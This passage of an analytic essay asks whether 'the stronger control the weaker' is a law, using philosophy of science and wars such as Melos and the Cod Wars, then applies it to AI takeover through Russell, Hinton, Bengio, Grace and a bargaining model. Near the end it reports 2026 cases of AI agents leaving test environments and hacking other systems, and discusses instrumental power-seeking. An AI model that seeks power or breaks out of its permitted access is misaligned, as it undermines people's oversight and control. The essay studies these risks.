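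Some scholars doubt that nonviolence ever had the advantage that Chenoweth and Stephan reported. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reanalysed the data and found the estimates unstable. They conclude that the evidence gives no clear basis for thinking that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective than violent ones, though they find no sign that nonviolence backfires. Nonviolent campaigns could succeed more often for reasons other than nonviolence. People may take up arms mainly against governments that would crush any peaceful protest, and those governments are hard to defeat by any method.

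Their criticism matters a great deal to someone choosing between peaceful protest and armed revolt. It matters less to the claim that the more powerful always control the weaker, which doesn't depend on which method works better. Chenoweth and Stephan count dozens of cases in the twentieth century in which people without an army defeated a government that had one. Even at the lower rate since 2010, such victories are too common to dismiss as flukes.

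A movement that brings down a ruler does not necessarily get to replace him. In September 2025 young people in Madagascar began protesting about water and power cuts. On 11 October soldiers from the army unit CAPSAT refused to fire on them and joined the protest. The president, Andry Rajoelina, had come to power in 2009 with the help of a mutiny in the same unit. He fled, and on 17 October a CAPSAT colonel took the oath as president.

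## What kind of generalisation is it, if it has exceptions?

Iceland, Haiti and the crowds in Manila all prevailed against opponents with far more soldiers and weapons, so the claim has exceptions. It can still be worth knowing, just as "birds can fly" is worth knowing even though penguins can't. But someone who relies on such a generalisation needs to know what kind it is and how far to trust it in a new case.

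### What philosophers ask of a law

Philosophers usually expect a law of nature to be general, true, and more than a coincidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* compares the statement that all gold spheres are less than a mile in diameter with the same statement about uranium spheres. Both are probably true. Nothing in physics prevents a gold sphere from being a mile wide, but none happens to exist. A uranium sphere that large is impossible, because a much smaller one would set off a chain reaction.

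A law also helps people answer "what if" questions. Anyone who tried to build the uranium sphere would fail, whereas someone rich enough might manage to build the gold one. Similarly, the Melians wanted to know what would happen if they resisted Athens. A list of islands that Athens had already taken could help them only if there was some reason behind the pattern.

Even a generalisation that answers such questions may fall short of a law. In *There are no Laws of the Social Sciences* (2004), the American philosopher John Roberts uses the example that all seawater is salty. He knows that a glass of water from the Atlantic would taste awful, but he doesn't count the generalisation as a law of nature, because it depends on how the Earth happened to form. The claim about power might be similar. Perhaps the strong have often ruled because armies were expensive and only rulers could pay for them.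 The claim would then be useful for as long as that remained true, but it would not be one of Stephen Miller's "iron laws".

A single counterexample, such as Iceland's success in the Cod Wars, affects the four versions of the claim very differently:

| Version of the claim | Effect of the Cod Wars |
|---|---|
| Exceptionless law | They refute it |
| Ceteris paribus law | They count against it unless an interfering factor explains Britain's failure, and the air base at Keflavík may do so |
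| Statistical tendency | They add one failure to the count |
| Weak version | None, since Britain's strength still gave it options that Iceland lacked |

One failure hardly changes a tendency. If the stronger side lost one more war, its record on Arreguín-Toft's list would fall from 143 wins in 200 (71.5 per cent) to 143 in 201 (71.1 per cent).

### Are there laws of history?

In 1942 the German-born philosopher Carl Hempel argued that historians need general laws as much as physicists do. As Daniel Little's *Hempel after 70 years* (2012) describes it, Hempel thought that to explain an event is to derive it from general laws together with particular facts. An explanation of the fall of Melos might go like this:

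1. Whenever a much stronger army besieges a city that nobody comes to help, the city falls.
2. Athens was much stronger than Melos and besieged it, and Sparta sent no help.
3. Therefore Melos fell.

Historians seldom write this way. Hempel answered that they leave out the laws and so give only an "explanation sketch". But step 1 is false as it stands, because besieging armies sometimes run out of food, fall ill or go home for the winter. Little thinks this problem is general, and that the social sciences have never produced laws strong enough for Hempel's purpose. People act out of self-interest, loyalty or religious belief, but none of these motives moves everyone all the time.

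According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011), the American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that only physicists can make their generalisations exact without borrowing terms from another science. Yellow fever helped to defeat the French in Saint-Domingue, for example, so a political scientist who wants to say exactly when a stronger army fails has to borrow terms like "virus" and "mosquito" from biology. Davidson concluded that there are no strict laws outside physics. Jerry Fodor, another American philosopher, accepted that other sciences have to explain the exceptions but insisted that a generalisation with exceptions can still be informative.

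Roberts denies that such generalisations are laws. He argues that any law about society would have to be hedged, meaning that it would have exceptions nobody could list in advance, and that there are no hedged laws. He supports the first premise by pointing out that a market or a state can consist of endlessly many different arrangements of people and things. For example, a country with high inflation might be hours away from being hit by a comet, and no economic law about inflation covers what would happen next.

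Harold Kincaid, in *Confirmation, Complexity and Social Laws*, rejects both the view that the social sciences fail as sciences because they lack laws and the view that laws are irrelevant to them. In a reply published alongside Roberts's chapter, he argues that the laws of physics also describe one cause among several. The law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies, but it isn't enough to predict how either will move, since other forces may be acting. He sees no reason to hold economics to a stricter standard than physics.

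Kincaid and Roberts both discuss Jeffrey Paige's 1975 study of conflict between landowners and cultivators. Paige found that commercial haciendas, a type of large estate, tended to lead to revolt, while plantations tended to lead to labour reform. Kincaid argues that the evidence justifies these conclusions. Roberts agrees, but he treats them as precise statistics that people may reasonably expect to hold in similar societies, and sees no benefit in calling them laws.

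Much of this dispute is about the word "law". Even if Kincaid is right, Paige's success gives little support to Miller or the Athenian envoys. Paige compared particular kinds of estate and found that the weak behaved differently on each, which is not a general law about the strong and the weak.

### Does "other things being equal" mean anything?

Philosophers have a standard objection to ceteris paribus laws. "The stronger control the weaker" is false without a hedge, but if we add "unless something stops them", it may be trivially true, because whatever caused an exception would count as something that stopped them.

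The philosopher Marc Lange imagines someone who says she can run a four-minute mile. Each time she fails, she adds an exception, such as "not on this track" or "not on sunny Tuesdays in March". It soon becomes clear that she hasn't committed herself to anything.

Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey replied that a hedge is like a cheque, because whoever uses a hedge promises to explain every exception by some factor for which there is independent evidence. Britain's failure against Iceland can be explained in this way, because NATO was already using Keflavík to track submarines.

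This test is too easy to pass. In *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* (1999), John Earman and John Roberts pointed out that it would admit the "law" that all spherical bodies conduct electricity, other things being equal. Whenever a sphere fails to conduct, its molecular structure explains why, and chemists can confirm that structure independently. One could defend a rule that the country with the warmer climate wins its wars in the same way. Argentina is warmer than Britain and lost the Falklands War in 1982, but Britain's better-trained troops would explain the exception, and there is plenty of independent evidence that they were better trained.

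A better reply is to make the claim comparative, so that more strength brings a better chance of control if everything else stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that researchers can test comparative laws by randomised experiment without knowing what all the other factors are. The survey experiment about China's island claims was such a test, and its result supported the comparative claim. Nobody expects the warm-country rule to pass such a test. But the comparative law is much more modest than Miller's claim. An extra division might raise an army's chance of winning from 10 to 12 per cent, which fits the comparative law but still leaves the army likely to lose.

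John Stuart Mill suggested a different reply in 1836. He wrote that a balloon is no exception to the law of gravity, because the real law is that heavy bodies *tend* to fall, and the balloon tends to fall even while the air holds it up. Similarly, the stronger might always tend to control the weaker, even when they fail to. Earman and Roberts object that a tendency which may or may not prevail doesn't explain what actually happens. Physicists can deal with this by adding up the forces on a balloon, but nobody has a comparable rule for combining military strength with economic factors such as petrol prices.

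Some philosophers think "other things being equal" just means "normally". In Gerhard Schurz's version, this implies that most cases fit the generalisation. The claim then depends on whether the more powerful control the weaker in most cases.

Michael Strevens (2012) may offer the most useful reply in *Ceteris Paribus Hedges*. He thinks the hedge refers to the conditions that the underlying mechanism needs, even if the speaker can't describe them. People could say that aspirin relieves headaches long before anyone knew how it worked, and they meant that it does so when nothing interferes with whatever makes it work. This makes sense for aspirin, which has one main way of working. But the strong control the weak in many ways, including starving, threatening and paying them, and each needs different conditions. A siege fails if food gets in, while a threat fails if the target doesn't believe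 that giving in will end the matter. On Strevens' account, it would probably be better to replace the claim with several narrower ones.

### What does a falling win rate show?

The stronger side's success rate on Arreguín-Toft's list fell from 88 per cent in 1800–49 to 49 per cent in 1950–99. The philosopher of science Karl Popper would have called this a trend and warned against treating it as a law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that a law applies universally, whereas a trend is a fact about a particular period of history and can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change.

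Extending the trend shows why he was right to worry. The share of wars won by the strong side fell by about 13 percentage points per half-century on average. At that pace, strong sides would win about 36 per cent of wars between 2000 and 2049, and their share would fall below zero before 2200, which is impossible.

The decline shows that the strong do not have the same chance of winning in every period. If they had a 71 per cent chance of winning each war, and the wars were independent of each other, the probability that they would win 21 or fewer of the 43 wars between 1950 and 1999 would be about 1 in 600. Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation, and something about the wars, or about which disputes became wars, must have changed.

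Popper also distinguished conditional predictions from prophecies, which are unconditional. Scientists usually predict that *if* one thing happens, another will follow. Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself. Societies are not isolated and do not repeat themselves. They also change as people learn things, and nobody can know in advance what people will discover. A strategist in 1835 could not have allowed for the machine gun or the helicopter.

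Hudelson argued in 1980 that Popper had not shown that laws of social development are impossible. But Popper's warning about trends doesn't depend on such laws being impossible. If mechanized armies or nationalism caused the decline, a forecaster should ask whether those causes are still present and what else has changed since.

### Over what range does it hold?

The American philosopher James Woodward thinks that how far a generalisation holds matters more than the traditional question of whether it is a law. A spring stretches twice as far when the weight on it doubles, until the weight is too great and the spring deforms. This rule is not universal, but an engineer can rely on it within a known range.

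Woodward calls this property *invariance*. A generalisation relating a cause, *X*, to an effect, *Y*, is invariant if it still gives the right value of *Y* when something changes *X* without affecting *Y* by any other route. He and Christopher Hitchcock require this for at least two values of *X*, and the more values the generalisation works for, the more invariant it is. The statement about gold spheres isn't invariant at all, because nobody could change anything in a way that would make use of it. Lange objects that two values are too few to separate a law from an accident, but invariance can come in degrees wherever the minimum is set.

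In the claim, *X* is strength and *Y* is control. There are few clean historical tests, since strength rarely changes by itself. Persia's payments for Sparta's crews come fairly close to one, because they gave Sparta more ships and rowers without changing much else about the war with Athens. Sparta won, but Lysander's skill was also a cause.

France held Indochina for decades with a small army and then lost it with a much larger one. In the meantime, the Vietnamese had organised and armed themselves, so the loss doesn't show that sending more soldiers reduces control. The French had found a rule that worked against one kind of opposition and were now facing a different kind.

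The claim as a whole holds only under a narrow range of conditions because, as Baldwin argued, a resource that helps with one task may be useless for another. Extra soldiers help an army take a walled town across a wide range of army sizes and in very different centuries, but doubling its nuclear arsenal in 1975 would not have helped Britain catch more cod off Iceland.

### Mechanisms that pull both ways

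The philosopher Jon Elster thought social scientists should look for something between a law and a description. His *A plea for mechanisms* (1998) defines mechanisms as common and recognisable causal patterns "that are triggered under generally unknown conditions or with indeterminate consequences". He argues that mechanisms let us explain events but not predict them. For example, some children of alcoholics drink like their parents, and others avoid alcohol because of their parents. Nobody can tell in advance what a particular child will do, but either result is easy to understand afterwards.

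Sometimes both mechanisms operate on the same case. Elster borrows an example from Nancy Cartwright, who planted camellias in composted manure. Camellias grow well in rich soil, but the manure was still warm, and their roots can't tolerate heat.

A threat from a strong state also gives a weaker state a reason to submit, because it fears defeat, and a reason to resist, because it fears further demands. In 1939 the Baltic states gave in to Soviet demands, while Finland refused them. Greater strength in the threatening state may increase both fears.

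Explaining things this way is suspiciously easy, because some mechanism fits whatever happens. Johannes Persson makes a related objection in *The Best Swimmers Drown*. Learning more about an event's causes shouldn't normally threaten a correct explanation of it, but with Elster's mechanisms it seems to. "Estonia gave in because it feared defeat" sounds complete until we consider that Estonia also had reason to fear further demands. We then have to explain why one fear outweighed the other.

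The best remedy is to look for differences that were visible beforehand. Finland had a much larger army than Estonia, and its forests and lakes confined invading columns to a few roads. Estonia would probably have lost quickly, so fear of defeat had more influence on its decision. Two countries aren't enough to establish a rule, but a researcher could test this explanation on other threatened countries. Elster may therefore be too pessimistic about prediction, at least where someone has measured what triggers each mechanism.

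### Three other political laws

Other generalisations about politics have also been called laws and then turned out to have exceptions. Defenders of this claim could learn from how the defenders of those generalisations responded.

Duverger's law is the generalisation that a country will tend to have two main parties if the candidate with the most votes in each district wins the seat. The French political scientist Maurice Duverger proposed it in the 1950s. Small parties win few seats under this system, and voters desert them to avoid wasting their votes. Canada and India use the system but have long had more than two significant parties.

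William Riker rewrote the law in 1982 to allow for both. He made exceptions for countries where a third party nationally is one of the top two locally, as in Canada, and for countries where one party would beat each of its rivals in a straight contest, as he thought India's Congress party could. Observers can check for both conditions without waiting to see how many parties survive, so the revised law can still be proved wrong. But Riker fitted it to exceptions he already knew about, and only later elections could test it fairly. Britain's 2024 election fits it poorly. Labour won 63 per cent of the seats with 34 per cent of the vote, while Reform UK won 14 per cent of the vote and five of the 650 seats. The system worked against small parties, as Duverger expected, but millions of people still voted for them.

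Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist, argued in 1911 that a small group of leaders ends up controlling every large organisation. He called this the iron law of oligarchy. He drew largely on the German Social Democrats, whose members believed in equality. Leaders acquire expertise, run the party's newspapers and get used to their positions, while most members have neither the time nor the knowledge to challenge them.

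The International Typographical Union, an American printers' union, was an exception. It had two organised parties that competed for office, and sitting leaders regularly lost. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied it in the 1950s. They asked what was unusual about printers, rather than dismissing the union as a fluke or deciding that Michels was simply wrong. They found that printers spent much of their free time together, that union leaders earned little more than ordinary members, and that local branches had been strong before the national union was. On this account, oligarchy is to be expected where such conditions are missing. But one union can't show which of the conditions mattered most.

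Many political scientists believe that democracies almost never go to war with each other, a claim known as the democratic peace. In 1988 Jack Levy called this the nearest thing to an empirical law in international relations. But in 1999 India and Pakistan, both with elected governments, fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir. Defenders of the claim reply that Pakistan's army ran the operation with little civilian control. The army overthrew the prime minister that October, which supports their reply.

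But the widely used Polity ratings had put Pakistan above the usual threshold for a democracy in 1998. If a country stops counting as a democracy whenever it fights another democracy, the law that democracies never fight each other is true by definition. Defenders can avoid this by using ratings made before the war, even if they then have to accept an exception. A case like Kargil is easily compatible with a law that says "almost never", but it refutes one that says "never".

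Lipset and his colleagues seem to have handled their exception best, because they used it to find out when the generalisation holds. Studies of strategy and mechanization in war similarly help to show when the more powerful control the weaker. Miller and the Athenian envoys offered no conditions.

### Which base rate should a forecaster use?

Suppose someone has to estimate a much stronger state's chance of winning a war that is about to start. A sensible first step is to look up the *base rate*, which is how often the stronger side has won similar wars. The wars counted as similar are the *reference class*, and the base rate can depend heavily on which wars are included.

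| Reference class | Wars | Stronger side won | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arreguín-Toft's whole list | 200 | 71.5% | 65–77% |
| Wars of 1950–99 | 43 | 48.8% | 35–63% |

The choice can reverse a decision. If the strong state valued victory at 100 and failure at −150, a 71.5 per cent chance of winning would give it an expected gain of about 29, while a 48.8 per cent chance would give it an expected loss of 28.

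The English logician John Venn described the difficulty in the nineteenth century. He supposed that nine out of ten English people are harmed by living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with consumption benefit from it. Both could be true, and a consumptive Englishman still couldn't work out from them whether to go. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics.

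Reichenbach's advice would lead a forecaster to use the wars since 1950, because a war in 2026 has more in common with them than with the colonial conquests of the 1800s. But this narrower class contains only 43 wars, so the true rate could easily be 40 or 60 per cent. Narrowing it further, to recent wars against a state beside a vital sea route, would leave almost no cases. A forecaster can start from a figure near 50 per cent and adjust it for what is known about the particular war, such as whether the weaker side has outside support.

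The base rate also has to match the question being asked. Neither figure in the table is the chance that a threat will work, because the list leaves out disputes that ended without a war. The figures also don't give the chance that the winner will still be in control ten years later.

A case is too unlike the sample when it has a feature that clearly affects the result and that few or none of the sampled cases share. Being unusual isn't enough, since every war is unusual in some way. In February 2026, the important feature of a war with Iran was Iran's ability to close the Strait of Hormuz. The record of 43 mostly unrelated wars was a poor guide to the effects of closing it.

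A single close precedent may have been more informative. In 1956 Britain and France, together with Israel, attacked Egypt after it nationalised the Suez Canal. They were winning the fighting, but Egypt blocked the canal with sunken ships, Europe ran short of oil, and the United States refused to support the pound until Britain withdrew. A forecaster who thought of Suez would have paid more attention to oil and less to the number of aircraft on each side. But one precedent is weak evidence, and in 2026 the United States had no stronger ally that could make it stop.

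## What does the claim imply about people and AI systems?

Nobody has a list of past contests between people and AI systems more capable than they are, so a forecaster has no base rate to start from. Several prominent computer scientists have reasoned instead from the claim about power, or from something close to it. In steps, the argument is:

1. AI systems will become more capable than people.
2. Greater capability brings greater power.
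3. The more powerful control the weaker.
4. Therefore people will lose control to AI systems.

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, wrote in 1951 that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control." Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, explains Turing's prediction by pointing out that intelligence gives people power over other species. If people build systems more intelligent than themselves, they will have to keep power forever over entities far more powerful than they are.

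In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called this the gorilla problem. According to the Taipei Times (2024), the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human line about 10 million years ago, and the species with the bigger brain came to dominate the world. In an interview with the Carnegie Council (2020), Russell said that nobody had offered even a plausible account of how a less intelligent species could control more intelligent entities forever. But he regards this as a problem to solve, and proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore let people correct them.

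At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton said that we have only one model of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, "a mother being controlled by her baby" (Fortune, 2025). He wants developers to give AI systems something like a mother's instincts, so that they will look after people instead of replacing them.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) base their argument more on power than on intelligence. They argue that two parties can keep the peace if each can destroy the other, but that a deal is unlikely to last once one side is sure to win. They add that strong imbalances of power between human groups have generally turned out badly for the weaker one. They prefer to compare AI systems to invasive species, because companies are designing these systems to do what people do now. They conclude that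 people should not build superintelligent agents without first finding a way to make them safe.

Russell, Hinton and Bengio all describe ways to avoid losing control, so none of them treats the claim as a law without exceptions. Their arguments require only that the more powerful tend to control the weaker, and that there is reason to think AI would be a typical case.

### Power to do things and power over people

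Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do. If "power" means that, a more powerful AI system gets its way against people by definition. Whether a more capable system would also get its way depends on whether capability brings that kind of power. A brilliant system without money, machinery or an internet connection could achieve little against anyone's wishes.

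Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, finds a related gap in the usual argument that AI systems would seek power. The argument is that money, energy and technology help with almost any goal. But these give power *to* do things, which one party can gain without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes richer, and patients become more capable too. The argument needs a further reason to show that AI systems would gain power *over* people.

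Bales considers two reasons an AI system might have to control people. It might use their labour, or it might stop them from switching it off. Both reasons apply only within a certain range of ability. A weak system couldn't take control, while a system far more capable than people might have little use for their work and face little danger from their anger. If force is risky, even a system in the middle of the range might do better by trading with people, as countries often do with each other.

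This doesn't make the most capable systems safe. Bales points out that an AI system could deprive people of resources, or leave them with no influence over how civilisation develops, without giving them any orders. Similarly, people seldom tell gorillas what to do, but they decide whether the gorillas' forest becomes farmland. If control includes deciding what happens to someone, as it does for the Melians, people could lose control to a system that took no interest in them.

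### Do the more intelligent control the less intelligent?

Taken literally, Hinton's remark is wrong, because some parasites steer animals much more intelligent than themselves. One fungus, which has no nervous system, makes carpenter ants climb a plant and lock their jaws on a leaf. The fungus kills the ants there and later releases its spores. The jewel wasp is probably no cleverer than a cockroach, but it stings the cockroach in the brain to stop it from trying to escape. The wasp then leads the cockroach by an antenna to a burrow, where a wasp larva eats it alive.

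These cases show that a less intelligent organism can control a more intelligent one if it has access to what produces the other's behaviour. Developers have such access to an AI system, since they can read and change every number in it. But the fungus evolved its method over a very long period of natural selection on particular hosts, and it controls only a few of the ant's last movements. People would have to work out a method by thinking, for systems that change every few months. The evidence from parasites is also subject to a selection effect, because the ones that failed to control their hosts left no descendants to study.

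In TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Hinton explains that a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, that hormones reward her for looking after it, and that she genuinely cares. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, objects that mothers often learn to love their babies over time rather than automatically. That makes maternal care harder to copy, but a baby still influences a mother who has learned to love it.

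In 1974 the American biologist Robert Trivers proposed a theory of how far that influence goes. A mother is equally related to all her children, while a child is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling. Suppose another month of milk adds 3 units to a baby's chances of surviving and having children of its own, but takes 4 from a future full sibling's. Natural selection then favours mothers who stop, because the loss is greater than the gain. But it also favours babies who demand more, because the sibling's loss counts only half as much for them, or 2 units. Babies therefore scream at weaning, and mothers usually wean them anyway.

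A baby can change what its mother does, but mostly by getting her to do things she is already disposed to do for it. She decides where it lives, what it eats and when it goes to bed. Hinton's example is good evidence that a weak party can do well if a strong one cares about it, but much weaker evidence that the weak party can be in control. If AI systems came to treat people as a good mother treats a baby, people might be safe and happy, but they would lose most of their say over their own lives.

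Differences in intelligence among people offer another test of the claim. For decades Sweden gave nearly all its young men a cognitive test before military service. The economists Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer compared the scores of more than a million men with their later careers. The typical chief executive of a large company had scored in the top 17 per cent, so roughly one man in six had done at least as well. When social skills and height were included, the typical chief executive ranked in the top 5 per cent. Even so, managers who had better combinations of these traits but never ran a large company outnumbered these chief executives by more than a hundred to one.

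Another group of economists, led by Ernesto Dal Bó, found that Swedish politicians also scored above average, and that those in higher offices scored higher. Intelligence therefore seems to help, but the people in charge are seldom the most intelligent in the country. Grace (2022) gives several similar examples in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. Elephants don't control gnats, and someone with an IQ of 130 earns only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average intelligence.

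The Swedish figures can't show what would happen if the gap in intelligence were much larger. The cleverest conscript still had one body and 24 hours a day, and nobody could make a million copies of him. Boards and voters also consider more than intelligence when they choose leaders. The figures measure how much intelligence matters within working institutions, which may be quite different from how much it matters to a party trying to get around them.

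Grace also doubts the usual account that people dominate other species because of their intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The difference comes from what people have learned, shared and saved up over thousands of generations, and from how well they now work together. The history of gorillas supports this. People became a serious threat to gorillas only in the last few centuries, with guns, logging and large-scale farming, although human brains have been about their present size for some 300,000 years and intelligence barely changed in that time.

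This weakens the gorilla comparison less than it seems to. Developers train AI systems on much of what people have written down, so the systems don't have to start with Stone Age knowledge. Grace herself guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating. But they might still lack the rights, jobs and trust that let people use such knowledge.

### Would a capable system seek control?

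The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with motivation. Being able to work out how to reach a goal is different from wanting to rule others, and he saw no law that makes intelligent beings want to conquer. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, made a similar argument with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in 2019. They argued that the drive to dominate comes from humans having evolved as a social species, which machines did not. LeCun also expects AI systems to stay subservient, however intelligent they become, because people set their goals.

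Intelligence doesn't imply a wish to dominate, but the usual answer is that a system doesn't need that wish to seek power. Bengio and colleagues argue that staying in operation and gaining resources are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system may pursue both even if its goal is harmless. "Goal" here means only what the system reliably acts to bring about, whatever goes on inside it. They also dispute that people can simply set a system's goals. Developers may describe a goal badly, or a system may learn one that fits its training but leads it to act differently afterwards.

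Grace has a good reply to part of this. Taking over the universe would help with nearly any goal, including finding romance, but it is so difficult and takes so many resources that hardly anyone should consider it. Nobody has shown whether it would ever be worth the effort for an AI system. Customers may also prefer systems that carry out a task predictably to ones that pursue a result by any available means. But seizing control presumably gets easier as a system becomes more capable, so Grace's point is less reassuring about much stronger systems than about today's.

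Events in 2026 give limited support to the answer to Pinker and LeCun. Egan (2026) reports in *Godfather of AI* that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that their models had left closed test environments and hacked into other systems. Meta disclosed a similar case in August. Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist, told Egan that the agents were only trying to complete their goals and had no idea they were cheating. If so, a system can break through limits without any desire for power, though hacking something to finish a task is still very far from trying to rule people.

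Not everyone reads the cases as warnings. According to an article in the Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika (2026), some people in the industry say that the systems merely followed instructions and that critics are treating them as human. It also reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity, saying it had no basis in research. Hinton replied that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. Huang is right that no data, including the record of human wars, support a precise figure. But Hinton's point stands if the chance is anywhere near that high, and Huang offered no evidence that it is much lower.

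### Better software and the people who own it

People already use software that is far better than they are at particular tasks. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* mentions this as the main objection to the idea that superior AI will take control. For example, a navigation program makes hundreds of decisions on a long drive, but the driver chooses the destination.

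According to the page, this might not last. If AI systems get better at making decisions in general, people will let them make more, including decisions about what to aim for. A driver can tell whether the car has reached Paris, but the owner of a company that AI systems run may have trouble telling whether they have served his interests. A child who inherits a company has similar trouble judging the adults who offer to manage it. The record of software is therefore good evidence only about systems whose results people can check.

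Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take the argument further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People's power comes mostly from technology rather than better brains, and AI is more technology for them to use. Narayanan and Kapoor think a capable system becomes powerful only if people give it permissions and resources. They recommend familiar precautions, such as audits, monitoring and giving each system only the access its task requires.

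This is the same distinction as between strength and control, and it makes the second step of the argument depend on human decisions. It is less certain that people will decide wisely. Bengio and colleagues note that competition between companies and between countries rewards those who build more autonomous systems. A firm that makes a person approve every action will lose business to a firm that doesn't, unless the approvals prevent expensive mistakes. In the cases disclosed in 2026, agents got into systems that nobody had given them access to. So far, people have caught the agents and can still shut them down, but the disclosed cases don't include any that nobody noticed.

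Grace observes that the case for AI takeover would apply almost word for word to corporations. They pursue goals, they can do things no individual can, and their goals don't match everyone else's. They cause real harm but haven't taken over the world. Grace suggests that this may be because corporations consist of people, who can restrain them somewhat. If all of an oil company's workers refused to come in, it would produce no oil. An AI system that could do without human workers would not have that limit.

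### What would people have to bargain with?

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses bargaining theory to ask how long people could rely on being needed. In the model, people and an AI system divide a fixed stock of resources, such as land, energy and materials. AI makes resources more productive when people use them. If it makes them four times as productive, people need only a quarter of the stock to be as well off as they were before AI.

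If the AI system doesn't care about people at all, it will leave them resources only in return for something, such as their labour or the institutions and infrastructure they maintain. The table assumes that the system would produce 100 units of whatever it pursues if it had the whole stock and full human cooperation. It also assumes that people will cooperate fully if they get a tenth of the stock.

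| AI's output if it keeps everything and does without people | AI's output if it leaves people a quarter | Largest share it would leave them | How well off that leaves people (before AI = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 75 | 40% | 160 |
| 80 | 75 | 20% | 80 |
| 100 | 75 | 0 | 0 |

(The last column measures people's position by the old resources that would give them as much. A fifth of the stock, at four times the productivity, is worth four-fifths of what they had.)

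In the top row, the AI system gains by leaving people a quarter of the output, because it keeps 75 and would produce only 60 without them. In the middle row it would do better alone, because it would produce 80. In general, exchange can keep people as well off as before only if the AI system would lose more than a quarter of its output without them. This is true however capable the system is, because multiplying every output in the table by ten wouldn't change which option leaves it with more.

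Meeting the condition makes a deal that is good for people possible but doesn't guarantee it. In the top row, any share between 10 and 40 per cent would leave the AI system better off than no deal. If it had nearly all the bargaining power, for example because it could wait longer, it would offer people barely more than they would get if talks failed. If failure would cost them 30 per cent of their former welfare, they would then accept about 15 per cent of the stock and end up almost 30 per cent worse off than before AI, even though the system badly needed them.

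People can also bargain with threats, which add to the leverage they have from being needed. If an AI system would lose only 10 per cent of its output without people, they could still keep their quarter if they could also destroy more than 15 per cent of that output. If the system is fully independent, they would have to be able to destroy more than a quarter. The system's capability does matter here, because being able to destroy 30 units is enough against a system that produces 100, but not against one that produces 200.

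Once both kinds of leverage are gone, people stay as well off as before only if the AI system cares about them enough. Mohseni represents care as a number from 0, where the system ignores human welfare, to 1, where it pursues only human welfare. With the figures used here, the minimum care needed to keep people as well off is about 0.28 if the system can produce 1 unit from the whole stock, 0.80 if it can produce 10, and 0.98 if it can produce 100. These numbers depend on the units chosen for each side's welfare, so only the upward trend is meaningful. The trend assumes that the system can always use more resources and that its use for them grows much faster than people's.

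Mohseni assumes, rather than proves, that AI systems will become independent of people and that people's threats will matter less as AI systems produce more. Someone who expects that new jobs only people can do will keep appearing could accept every theorem in the model and still think exchange will protect people. The model's main contribution is to show what must be true for that to happen.

Economic growth might greatly reduce the share of resources that people need. If people could use resources a hundred times as productively, they would need only 1 per cent of the stock, and an AI system that would lose 2 per cent of its output without them could still have a reason to provide that share. Mohseni accepts this, but answers that a fully independent system that did not care about people at all would have no reason to leave them even 1 per cent. There is also a limit to how far technology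 can reduce people's need for land, food and energy.

Another objection is that an AI system that doesn't need people might leave them alone. Mohseni agrees that people would then lose nothing. That outcome depends on whether the system has a use for what people own. It could harm them without attacking anyone, by outbidding them for land and energy.

Mitochondria, which supply energy inside most complex cells, may be a more hopeful example. Their ancestors were free-living bacteria, and they have survived for more than a billion years inside much larger partners. But one single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do one of their essential jobs. Similarly, the number of horses in the United States collapsed once tractors and cars replaced them. Dogs have done much better, but people control their breeding.

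### Which human restraints carry over?

Few of the conditions that made control nearly complete in human cases hold for AI systems yet, because AI systems still need people and people can still act together against them. AI systems run on chips that people make, in buildings that people supply with power. This gives people a good deal of leverage, but some have more than others. Mohseni shows that if an AI system can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, the groups will compete until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. Leverage belongs to whoever controls something the system can't get elsewhere, such as the most advanced chips. Everyone else then depends on how that group treats them. The leverage may also end, as Iceland's did when the United States no longer needed its air base.

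Coordination may restrain AI systems less well than it has restrained rulers. People have restrained rulers partly by outnumbering them, but they can't count on outnumbering AI systems. Bengio and colleagues point out that such a system could make as many copies of itself as its computers can run. Rulers have also fallen because soldiers would not fire on a crowd that might include their neighbours. A government whose police and soldiers were perfectly obedient machines would have less to fear from its people. AI could therefore weaken a restraint on powerful people without taking control itself.

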